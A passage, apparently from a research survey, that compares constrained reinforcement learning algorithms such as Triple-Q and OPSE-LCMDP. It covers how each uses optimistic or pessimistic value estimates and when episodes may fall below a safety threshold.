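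The 2024 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues does evaluate each candidate policy beforehand, using stored transitions. Unlike the estimates in a conservative test, its estimates only have to be optimistic, and the total amount by which they exceed the true values of the policies played must grow slowly.

In exchange, these algorithms do not control when losses occur. Their theorems allow a learner to fall below the threshold for many episodes at the start, which the cumulative constraint forbids unless the learner has already built up a budget. Some loss is unavoidable in their setting, because a learner without a known safe policy cannot guarantee even its first episode. A conservative learner does have a safe policy. OPSE-LCMDP, from *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, uses such a policy to keep every episode above the threshold, but this requires the pessimistic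 estimates that Triple-Q avoids.
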